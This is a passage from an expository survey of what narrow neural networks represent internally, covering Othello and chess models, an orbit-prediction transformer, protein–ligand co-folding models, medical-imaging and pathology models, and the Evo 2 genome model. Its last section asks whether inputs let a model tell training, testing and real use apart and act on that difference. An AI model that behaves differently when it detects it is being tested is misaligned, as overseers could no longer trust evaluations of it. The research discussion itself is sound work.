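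Merging all such boards would lead to avoidable mistakes later in the game. The networks scored 0.46, so they didn't merge them all, but they seem to have been biased towards the distinctions that matter for the next move.

Other results in the same paper show that these networks did have reusable knowledge, by the standard of reuse described at the start. The researchers retrained the networks to report which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer first trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Earlier training also helped all five network designs answer two other questions about the board.

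The two kinds of task may require different abilities. If a network represents the 64 squares separately, it can find the majority colour by adding them up. Giving each whole board a random label is harder, because the label has no simple relation to any square. A low R-IB or D-IB therefore doesn't mean that the board is useless for every new task.

### A board assembled from local rules

The way Othello-GPT computes its board may also limit what it can carry over. Researchers who traced the computation in the version trained on random games found many rules that each cover a few squares. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is sometimes wrong, and the network's internal board is then wrong too until other rules correct it in later layers.

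The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal in Othello, and individual units in just three of the eight layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

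The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. It isn't obvious what a compact algorithm would look like in this network. A person would replay the game move by move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. If it computes a board in a late layer, the earlier layers can't use that board to process the next move, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs many local checks.

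Local rules can still produce coherent results. The version of the model that uses them survived detours and treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike. But its rules apply to particular squares, so they offer no obvious way to play on a larger board. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied could solve much larger puzzles after a small adjustment, partly because its designers chose a network that applies the same weights to every square.

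### An orbit model without a law of gravity

Physics allows a stricter test, because a short formula can describe a huge range of events. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides and falling objects:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

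Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence described a different solar system with up to ten planets. The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that no planet would move.

The researchers then retrained it to output the force on a planet. They gave it about 9,000 systems with known forces, along with two known values from each of the systems in the test. To see what law its predictions followed, they used a program that searches for a formula relating the predicted force to the masses and the distance. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was

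F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The network probably hasn't stored these formulas as laws. The search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, that formula may fit their errors, which differ from sample to sample. But the experiment does show that the network didn't generalise from the known forces in the way Newton's law requires. This agrees with a broader test, in which the network was retrained 100 times on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

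The network may have had no reason to learn everything in the formula. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so an ideal predictor of positions can ignore it. The two known forces from each test system partly make up for this because they contain information about the masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the masses can be inferred from their paths, but the recovered formula was still wrong.

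### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure more to how the researchers set up the network. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, a linear map from the model's tokens to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clumps. A network that represents position this poorly can't easily compute distances, which the law of gravity requires.

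They made three changes in a simpler simulation:

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps in a row, and planets fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They varied how many past positions the network could use.

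In the network with a window of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. In the network with a window of two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the properties of the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

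Two positions can be enough because gravity determines how a planet's velocity changes. For short time steps Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the path, so calculating the pull is a natural way to predict the next position.

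The evidence for a Newtonian model is limited. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes. They didn't edit the force inside the network to see whether its predictions changed, and they didn't repeat the retraining test that the original model had failed. Their star also had the same mass in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which was in the input. The lower score with a long window shows that the force isn't equally easy to decode from every trained network, but an untrained network would be a better control. A window of two positions would be too short for the original data, where stars had different masses, because two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not the mass of its star.

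These results show that an ordinary transformer can come to represent forces without being given the formula, but not that training for accuracy leads a network to represent them, since the network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately. The researchers chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law requires no more. That is a much weaker hint than the law itself, and it would suit many other physical processes, but someone studying an unknown process wouldn't know how long to make the window. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

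The theory of optimal prediction helps explain why accuracy doesn't settle the matter. For a given star, a planet's current position and velocity determine the force on the planet and all its future positions. So do its ellipse and its place and direction of travel on that ellipse. Both descriptions contain the information an ideal predictor needs, so the training data gives no reason to prefer one. They would differ in a new environment. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still apply.

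### Molecules that stay in a ruined pocket

Networks that predict molecular structures are useful in drug design, where physics also determines the correct answers. Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models take a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical formula, and predict the shape of the two together. In a standard test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms (about the width of two hydrogen atoms) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

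In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by disrupting the pocket where a protein binds another molecule. They started with an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Eleven of the enzyme's amino acids touch the ATP, and some hold it in place because their positive charges attract its negative ones. In separate tests, they replaced all eleven with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and would fill the pocket; or with amino acids whose properties differed sharply from the originals.

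All four models continued to place the ATP in or near the original pocket. With the bulky replacements, two models left it entirely inside the pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. In physics-based simulations, ATP was bound to the intact enzyme 61% of the time, to the glycine version 42% of the time, and never to the other two altered versions. So only the predictions for those two versions are clear errors.

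Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 protein–ligand pairs in the same ways. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed where they were. The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with three positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and another model moved it partly out of the pocket. They also attached methyl groups to a sugar, which makes it bind less strongly to the protein, and a model called Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first group. In the simulations, however, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that point and left the pocket only after the second.

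In the study's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that these models learn to predict structures for pairs known to bind, so it is "perhaps unsurprising" that they can't recognise pairs that don't. This limits what the ruined pockets can show, because a model might represent charges and collisions well but still have learned that every ligand in its input belongs somewhere on the protein. The objection doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the models could have put the ligand elsewhere on the surface, and overlapping atoms are wrong wherever the ligand is.

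The objection also shows that the models have learned something about the source of their data. Researchers selected the training examples because the molecules bind, so a model that always predicts binding is right about them. Another reviewer argued that the predictions for the altered pockets were unreliable, judging by the models' own confidence scores. Masters and colleagues replied that, among AlphaFold 3's predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% of those for the ruined pockets kept the ligand in its original position, compared with 78% for the intact pockets.

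A likely explanation is that most of these models look up proteins with related sequences and known structures before they make a prediction. Changing eleven amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so much of the input stays the same.

A larger study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026), fits this explanation. It replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with others chosen to disrupt the proteins' structure. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40% of their sequence changed. It also missed changes in 15 proteins known to switch between folds, even when the mutations targeted the regions responsible for the switching. ESMFold, which doesn't look up related sequences, changed its predictions far more, though nobody knows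 whether the new structures are correct.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures. But its predictions were just as stable for proteins without close relatives in its training data, so it can't simply be reproducing one memorised structure for each protein.

As with the orbits, some researchers want to add the missing bias. Markus Lill, a co-author of the study, says in the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics* that future models should have the laws of physics and chemistry built in. *Boltz-1 as a force field* examines whether one co-folding model's design and training objective make those laws hard to learn.

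### How a probe can succeed where these tests fail

A probe for the current intersection was at least 91% accurate on taxi networks that couldn't handle a detour. One reason is that the probe can give the same answer for two routes to the same corner even when the rest of the activations differ, and the network's next directions may depend on those differences. If they do, the world model is not causally complete in Li and colleagues' terms, because the state that the probe recovers doesn't determine the output alone. The test with two routes to one corner can reveal this, since every such pair would pass if the state alone determined which continuations the network allowed.

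Interventions don't rule this out either. When researchers edit a network's internal board and its predicted moves change to match, this shows that the board affects the output, but other things could affect it too. Balogh and Jelasity found that a chess network can use its internal board for most moves and still make illegal ones when an opponent looks for its weak points.

Researchers usually fit and test a probe on ordinary examples, so its accuracy is weak evidence about unusual ones. The taxi probe was tested on normal rides, but a detour takes the network somewhere such a ride would rarely go, and the network may lose track of its position there. In Othello, the two kinds of test agree better. The version trained on random games had the more accurate internal board and was also the one that kept making legal moves after forced ones.

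Retraining on a few examples tests which information a network most readily reuses for a new task. A probe can draw on thousands of labelled games and whichever layer works best, whereas a network retrained on 100 examples has much less data to learn from and produces its new output from the last layer. In Karvonen's chess network, editing the board in that layer hardly affected the moves, while editing it in the middle layers did. If other networks are similar, the information closest to the output concerns the next move, and a small amount of retraining will tend to build on that. A network can therefore fail the test even though the full board is present a few layers earlier, where longer retraining might make use of it.

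## What medical and biological models record about patients, hospitals and species

Co-folding models learned that the molecules in their training data usually bind, which reflects how researchers chose the examples. Medical images also carry information about the patient, scanner and hospital they came from. A network that learns to detect disease might learn any of this information if it helps predict the diagnosis.

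Suppose that 10% of a hospital's young patients and 40% of its old patients have a disease, and that a faint shadow on an X-ray is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a young patient with the shadow has an 18% chance of having the disease, and an old patient with it has a 57% chance. A network that can estimate age from the image will therefore make better predictions, even if nobody trained it to estimate age. But if doctors act on any probability above 50% that the network gives, they will miss young patients with the disease whose only sign is the shadow, and raise false alarms about healthy old patients who have the shadow.

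A network can use the make of a scanner as a shortcut, even though it has no medical connection to disease, unlike age, which is connected to many diseases. If one hospital supplied most of the severe cases in a dataset, a network could predict severity from traces of that hospital's equipment in the images, and its predictions would then fail at other hospitals.

### Race in medical scans

Radiologists widely believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it. They treated race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race as labels.

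They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random patient from a group a higher score than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A network can't raise its AUC by always choosing the largest group, which matters because some of these datasets have far more patients in one group than in the others.

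On chest X-rays, one network design reached AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99, and it still reached 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from collections it hadn't trained on. Networks for chest CT scans reached 0.87 to 0.96, and those for mammograms reached 0.81.

Gichoya and colleagues could not find out which features the networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached at most 0.65. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Differences in disease may have helped somewhat, since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75. But the usual networks reached 0.94 on patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

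Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to detect disease extracts it. The same caution applied to the network trained to identify chess players.

### A new output layer on a disease detector

Gichoya and colleagues also tested a disease detector and found that they could predict race from its activations. They concluded that such models might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated this test with better baselines. It has four steps:

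1. Train a network to detect diseases, in this case 14 conditions in 76,205 chest X-rays from a collection called CheXpert.
2. Freeze all its layers except the last, which turns 1,024 activations into diagnoses.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one and train only that layer to predict race.
4. Measure how well the new layer does on other patients.

The new layer is a linear probe. Glocker and colleagues also added one to a network trained only on White patients, a network trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and a network with random weights. The table shows the AUC for telling each group from the other two.

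| What the frozen layers had trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Two baseline networks did about as well as the disease detector at predicting race, so the detector's AUC of 0.78 is not proof that it had learned to recognise race. One baseline was trained on photographs and had never processed a medical image, but its features for edges and textures were apparently enough. The other was a disease detector trained only on White patients, so it had no differences in race to learn from. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks.

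Someone with access to the disease detector's activations could still recover some information about race, but training on disease added almost nothing to what ordinary visual features provide. The images contain much more information about race than the detectors captured. When Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher on average than that of the frozen disease detectors.

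According to the theory of optimal prediction, a detector might not use this information because it would improve predictions very little. In MIMIC-CXR, a second collection of chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs appears in 27% of the scans of White and Asian patients and 16% of the scans of Black patients. For a predictor with no other information, knowing the patient's group would reduce the average log loss by only about 0.008 bits per scan. A network that can detect the fluid would probably gain even less.

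### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Glocker and colleagues explain the flaw in the frozen-layer test by describing three ways two tasks can be related. Suppose a network could compute two features, x₁ and x₂, from an X-ray, and the tasks are to predict a disease and some characteristic of the patient.

- The tasks use separate features. The disease depends only on x₁ and the characteristic only on x₂. A disease detector then has no reason to compute x₂, and the new layer fails.
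- The tasks use the same features, but their answers are unrelated. The disease depends on x₁ + x₂ and the characteristic on x₁ − x₂. The new layer succeeds, although the characteristic has no bearing on the diagnosis.
- The tasks use the same features and their answers are related. Both depend on x₁ + x₂. The new layer succeeds, and the diagnosis can't be separated from the characteristic.

One patient might have x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and another x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If the answers are unrelated, the disease detector gives both patients a score of 3, but their scores for the characteristic are 1 and −1, so a new layer can tell them apart.

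The test succeeds whether or not the answers are related, so Glocker and colleagues compare it to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. To look for a relation, they found the directions along which the activations varied most and checked whether patient groups differed along them. In the disease detector, the main direction separated healthy patients from ill ones. Younger patients clustered with the healthy ones, as expected, but they saw no obvious pattern for sex or race. In the network trained on all three tasks, sex, disease and race mostly varied along directions at right angles to each other, which suggests that the answers are largely unrelated.

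But this method can miss weak relations, and other results suggest that one exists. The detector's output for fluid around the lungs was distributed differently for Black patients. The detector also found 72% of such cases among Black patients, compared with 78% among White patients, even after the researchers matched the test groups for age and frequency of disease. The same matching removed a difference in how often the detector wrongly declared patients healthy, so that difference came mainly from the mix of patients in the test. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detectors use race, but they don't rule it out.

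### Stronger encoding and larger error gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared 3,456 disease detectors that they trained on MIMIC-CXR. They varied the disease, the demographic attribute under study, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They ran the frozen-layer test on each network and measured how much its rate of missed illness differed between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

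Networks that encoded a patient's age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger gaps between the corresponding groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks trained to recognise healthy patients, 0.71 for race in networks that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect a collapsed lung.

Yang and colleagues started every network from weights trained on ImageNet, so these aren't strictly narrow models. But the shared starting point helps with the problem that Glocker and colleagues found. Ordinary visual features can explain why race is decodable from all the networks, but not why it is more decodable from some than others. Those differences must come from the medical training. The mix of test patients alone also can't explain why one network has a larger gap than another, since networks for the same disease were tested on the same patients.

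A correlation doesn't show that the networks use the attribute, and Yang and colleagues note that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Some training settings might both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap for separate reasons. The highest correlations also involve age, which is related to many diseases, so a network that detects signs of disease will encode some information about age in any case.

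Their experiments with adversarial training come closer to testing whether the detector uses what it encodes about a patient's group. A second network is trained to predict the group from the detector's activations, and the detector is penalised whenever the second network succeeds. On new X-rays from the same collection, this method could close error gaps between groups with little loss in overall performance. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and attribute, it also gave the smallest gaps, on average, of the six training methods. When the researchers selected a network without using the outside data, choosing the one that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original collection.

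We would expect this if the networks had used demographic information as a shortcut. But adversarial training can change other features too, and just giving more weight to groups on which the network does badly also closed gaps on the original data. The encoding is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the gaps.

The two studies are compatible. Glocker and colleagues show that a typical disease detector does not necessarily encode race better than a network trained on photographs. Yang and colleagues show that detectors vary, and that those encoding more about their patients tend to perform less equally across groups. Neither study changed the encoded attribute inside a trained network to see whether the diagnosis changed, which is the kind of test Karvonen ran on the board encoded in a chess model.

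### Age and sex in place of race

A classifier for race may be detecting something else that differs between the groups in the data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested this with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained on videos from Stanford predicted the sex of patients at another medical centre, Cedars-Sinai, with an AUC of 0.85, and their age to within about nine years. They did worse on race, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.71.

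The researchers then varied the link between race and sex in the training data. At a bias of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. With no such bias, a network could hardly tell White patients from others, with an AUC of 0.57. As the bias approached 100%, the AUC rose towards 0.84, about the same as for a network predicting sex. A similar bias in age raised the AUC to about 0.85. But these biases made little difference to how well networks predicted sex or age.

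So a network can score well at predicting race by detecting sex, as long as the two are also correlated in the test data. It can also do so by detecting medical conditions. A simple statistical model that used only patients' recorded conditions, such as diabetes and kidney disease, separated White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai video networks did.

These networks, like those of Gichoya and colleagues, were trained directly to predict race, but the lesson also applies to probes. In CheXpert, Black patients are on average eight years younger than White patients, and 49% of their scans are of women, compared with 40% for White patients. A new layer that appears to detect race from a disease detector's internal features could be relying partly on age and sex. Such differences can explain only part of the information about race in chest X-rays, because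 Gichoya and colleagues got a much lower AUC when they predicted race from age, sex, disease and build together than when they used the images.

### Tissue images that cluster by hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, so a scanned slide contains information about where it was made as well as the patient's disease.

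Developers now train large networks, called pathology foundation models, on millions of small patches from such slides without giving them diagnoses. They then reuse the networks' activations for many tasks. A network trained from scratch only on tissue images is still a narrow model in the sense used here, despite its many uses.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether the activations of ten such models reflect biology more than they reflect the hospital. Their 2,000 patches showed five kinds of cancer, each from a different organ, and came from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar activations and calculated a robustness index:

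R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both numbers are totals over all patches. If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours have its cancer type and 40 come from its centre, R is 0.75. A value above 1 means that biology influences which patches are close together more than the centre does.

Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest index discussed, 0.74, which was worse than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon. A linear classifier identified the hospital from the models' activations with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Even for Virchow2, the figures were 96% and 79%, so a model with an index above 1 can still encode which hospital an image came from.

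These accuracies are not entirely comparable, because every patch carries the laboratory's stain but some may not contain enough tissue structure to identify the cancer. The study also had no untrained network as a baseline, and because stains differ in colour, almost any network might separate the centres to some extent. The study therefore shows how prominent the hospital is in these activations, but not how much of that is due to training.

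The models' mistakes show that the hospital affects predictions. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and examined the neighbours that caused its mistakes. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so by chance about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. They can't have come from the same slide as the patch, because they showed a different cancer. A linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the first classifier got wrong because of the hospital, although it could in principle have learned to ignore the stain.

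The models have also learned biology. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used tissue slices for which researchers had both a stained image and measurements of gene activity at each point. Gene activity isn't in the image, but it shows which kinds of cell are present. The team broke each model's activations down into thousands of features without using any labels, then checked how closely some group of features followed each of 52 cell identities without also following the others. Eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three models trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232.

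The same kind of baseline undermined the frozen-layer test for race, but here it supports the claim that the models learned from their training. Training on tissue made them represent cells better than ordinary visual features do. A supervised probe gave the same result, with scores of 0.436 to 0.537 for the pathology models and 0.333 to 0.346 for the other models.

### Attempts to remove the hospital's signature

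A model's information about hospitals may do no harm if the classifier built on top of the model can ignore it. That depends partly on the classifier's training data. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained classifiers to diagnose whole slides, increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. As the correlation grew, accuracy fell for all the models and datasets in the study. Accuracy generally held up better when the method of combining a slide's patches into one diagnosis learned how much weight to give each patch.

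The study also measured how tightly slides from one hospital cluster together, using a score that *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) introduced. The two models trained on images and text showed less clustering than any model trained on images alone. Text about a slide presumably describes the disease more than the stain, so training on it may favour biological features.

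Larger training sets also seem to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 pathology models and found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. They also tried to remove hospital differences by standardising the colours of the images and correcting the activations afterwards, but the models still did worse across hospitals. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes H0-mini, a smaller model distilled from a larger one, which was more robust to changes of stain and scanner than larger models.

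De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the hospital's influence cleanly after training. Hospitals treat different patients, so facts such as cancer risk are correlated with the hospital, and removing its influence may damage the model's information about them. Work in 2026 has had more success by retraining the models. Much of it uses PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). PathoROB's robustness index is on a different scale from the ratio above, so the values aren't comparable.

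*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained models to give similar activations to inputs that should count as the same. The index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and ended close to 0.9. The models' ability to group patches by biological class changed little, so most of the hospital's influence on which patches are close together wasn't necessary for representing the biology. However, the index measures only nearest neighbours, and a linear classifier can identify the hospital even when biology dominates the neighbourhoods, as with Virchow2.

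The differences between models also seem stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks by a new measure of robustness, and the rankings agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.90). How much a model's activations reflect the hospital therefore depends on the model and its training, as well as on the slides used to test it.

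### Evolutionary relatedness in genome models

Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter of a genome from the letters before it. Its developers trained it on more than 9 trillion letters from the genomes of organisms in all domains of life, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026).

Such a model can predict better if it infers the species. Cells read many genes in groups of three letters, and different groups can stand for the same amino acid. CTG and CTC, for instance, both stand for leucine. Species differ in how often they use each group. If one species uses CTG for 80% of its leucines and another for 20%, the model faces the same problem as the program that had to guess which factory a coin came from. The group used for each leucine is evidence about the species, and a better estimate of the species improves later predictions. Close relatives tend to use the groups in similar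 proportions, so an ideal predictor would treat their genomes similarly, without needing to represent common ancestry as such.

In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reported that distances between species in Evo 2's activations match distances on the evolutionary tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to reproduce this result. The replicators sampled about 5% of the genome of each of 2,458 bacterial species, ran the samples through Evo 2, and averaged the activations of one layer to get a single list of numbers per species.

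They then compared the species in three ways. They measured the angle between two species' lists. They also linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path between two species through these links, which follows any curves in the arrangement. Finally, they trained a linear projection to make the angles match evolutionary distances as closely as possible. The table shows each measure's correlation with distance on the evolutionary tree.

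| Distance inside Evo 2 | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between activations | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after a trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replication found a much weaker version of the same pattern. For the trained projection, the difference is larger than it looks, because Goodfire tested on branches of the tree that it had left out of training, while the replicators tested on the same species they had trained on, which should have been easier. The replicators suspect that their choice of species weakened their result, since they used three portions of a public dataset that may not cover the tree evenly.

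Evo 2 also learned from more than DNA. The replicators found that the data for a later stage of its training contains a tag about every 131,000 letters that states the organism's place in the tree of life. They kept these tags out of their own inputs, but the model may have learned to associate them with the surrounding DNA. This makes Evo 2 weaker evidence about what a model can learn from sequences alone.

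Simple letter counts might also explain part of the result. Related species tend to have similar proportions of each letter and of short strings of letters, and averaging activations over many parts of a genome preserves differences in these proportions. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) counted how often each of the 4,096 possible six-letter strings occurs in a sequence and used the counts for 57 tasks, such as recognising the regions that switch genes on. The counts did better than the activations of a small version of Evo 2 on 52 tasks, and adding the activations to the counts improved results on only eight tasks.

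That result doesn't hold for every genome model. NTv3 added useful information to the counts on 46 of the 57 tasks. It also did worse when the researchers rearranged each sequence without changing its six-letter counts, so it had learned something about the order of the DNA. These tasks concern what a stretch of DNA does, not which species it comes from. The evolutionary result needs the same control, a comparison of the tree with distances based on letter counts, but the replication didn't include one. If counts did as well as Evo 2's activations, the model's information about species might amount to a summary of how often short sequences appear in each genome, just as a chess network's information about players might amount to a running score of their moves.

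Protein models show a similar pattern. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* compared related proteins and found that fewer than 10% of the activations in a model's output layer carried the signal of evolutionary distance between them. The study derived these distances from the protein sequences, which are also the models' input, so a simple measure of similarity is again an important baseline.

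Evo 2 encodes some information about where parts of a genome came from. Viruses sometimes insert their DNA into bacteria, and Evo 2's developers reported an internal feature that responds to these insertions. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting them, tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked the viral regions cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. It scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

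The evidence about species comes from decoding, so it doesn't show that Evo 2 uses this information to predict DNA. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* mentions promising but early-stage experiments that steered the model's features to change the DNA it generates. A direct test would shift the activations for one species towards those of another and check whether the model's predictions take on the second species' preferences, such as encoding leucine as CTC instead of CTG.

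## Whether inputs tell a model that it is being trained, tested or used

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital, and a second hospital then starts to use it. The second hospital has a different scanner, which leaves different marks on its images. The network's input now contains evidence that training is over, and the network may retain it, as pathology models retain the signatures of medical centres. But four things have to happen before the network can act on the knowledge that it is in use:

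1. The input differs systematically between training and use.
2. The network retains the difference in its activations.
3. The network links the difference to the idea of being trained or used.
4. The network acts on that link, for instance by giving different diagnoses.

The same steps apply to telling a test from real use. A difference between inputs can also affect a network's output when the network hasn't linked that difference to anything. If the new scanner's marks look a little like fluid in the lungs, the diagnoses will change, although nothing in the network represents training or use.

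### Recognising where a photograph came from

A single image often contains enough information to identify the collection it came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large collections an image came from: YFCC, which consists of photos from Flickr, or CC or DataComp, whose images come from the wider web. After training on a million images from each collection, the network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

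As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from one collection. With few enough training images, a network could memorise which set each image belonged to, but on new images it did no better than guessing. The original network must therefore have found real differences between the collections.

That network received the name of the collection with every training image, which an ordinary narrow model does not. Liu and He also ran a fairer test of what such a model retains. They took a network that had learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of images from the three collections, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its activations. The classifier identified the collection 78.4% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the same kind of network had been trained only on ImageNet, which contains none of these images. Ordinary visual features therefore retain most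 of the information that distinguishes the collections, as they did for patients' race in chest X-rays. Liu and He did not report a result for an untrained network.

Even the linear classifier needed labelled examples from all three collections. A model in training receives only its training data. A different kind of image may later produce unusual activations, but the model has had no chance to learn what images from real use look like.

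### Content or image size

Liu and He concluded that their network relied on more than technical traces, because it still did well when they degraded all the images. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring and 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that these tests missed an important trace, the slight distortions that resizing leaves in an image. Networks receive every image at one standard size, so the distortions depend on the image's original size, and typical image size differs between the collections.

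Researchers trained three networks on the same task and then gave them computer-generated textures that showed no objects. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-by-640-pixel textures to CC, where that size is common.

In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image to the standard size, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which left only the changes caused by resizing. Networks trained on these remainders identified the collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves. The remainders probably still contain faint outlines of objects, so this doesn't completely separate size from content, but it shows that a network can identify the collection very well from little more than the effects of resizing.

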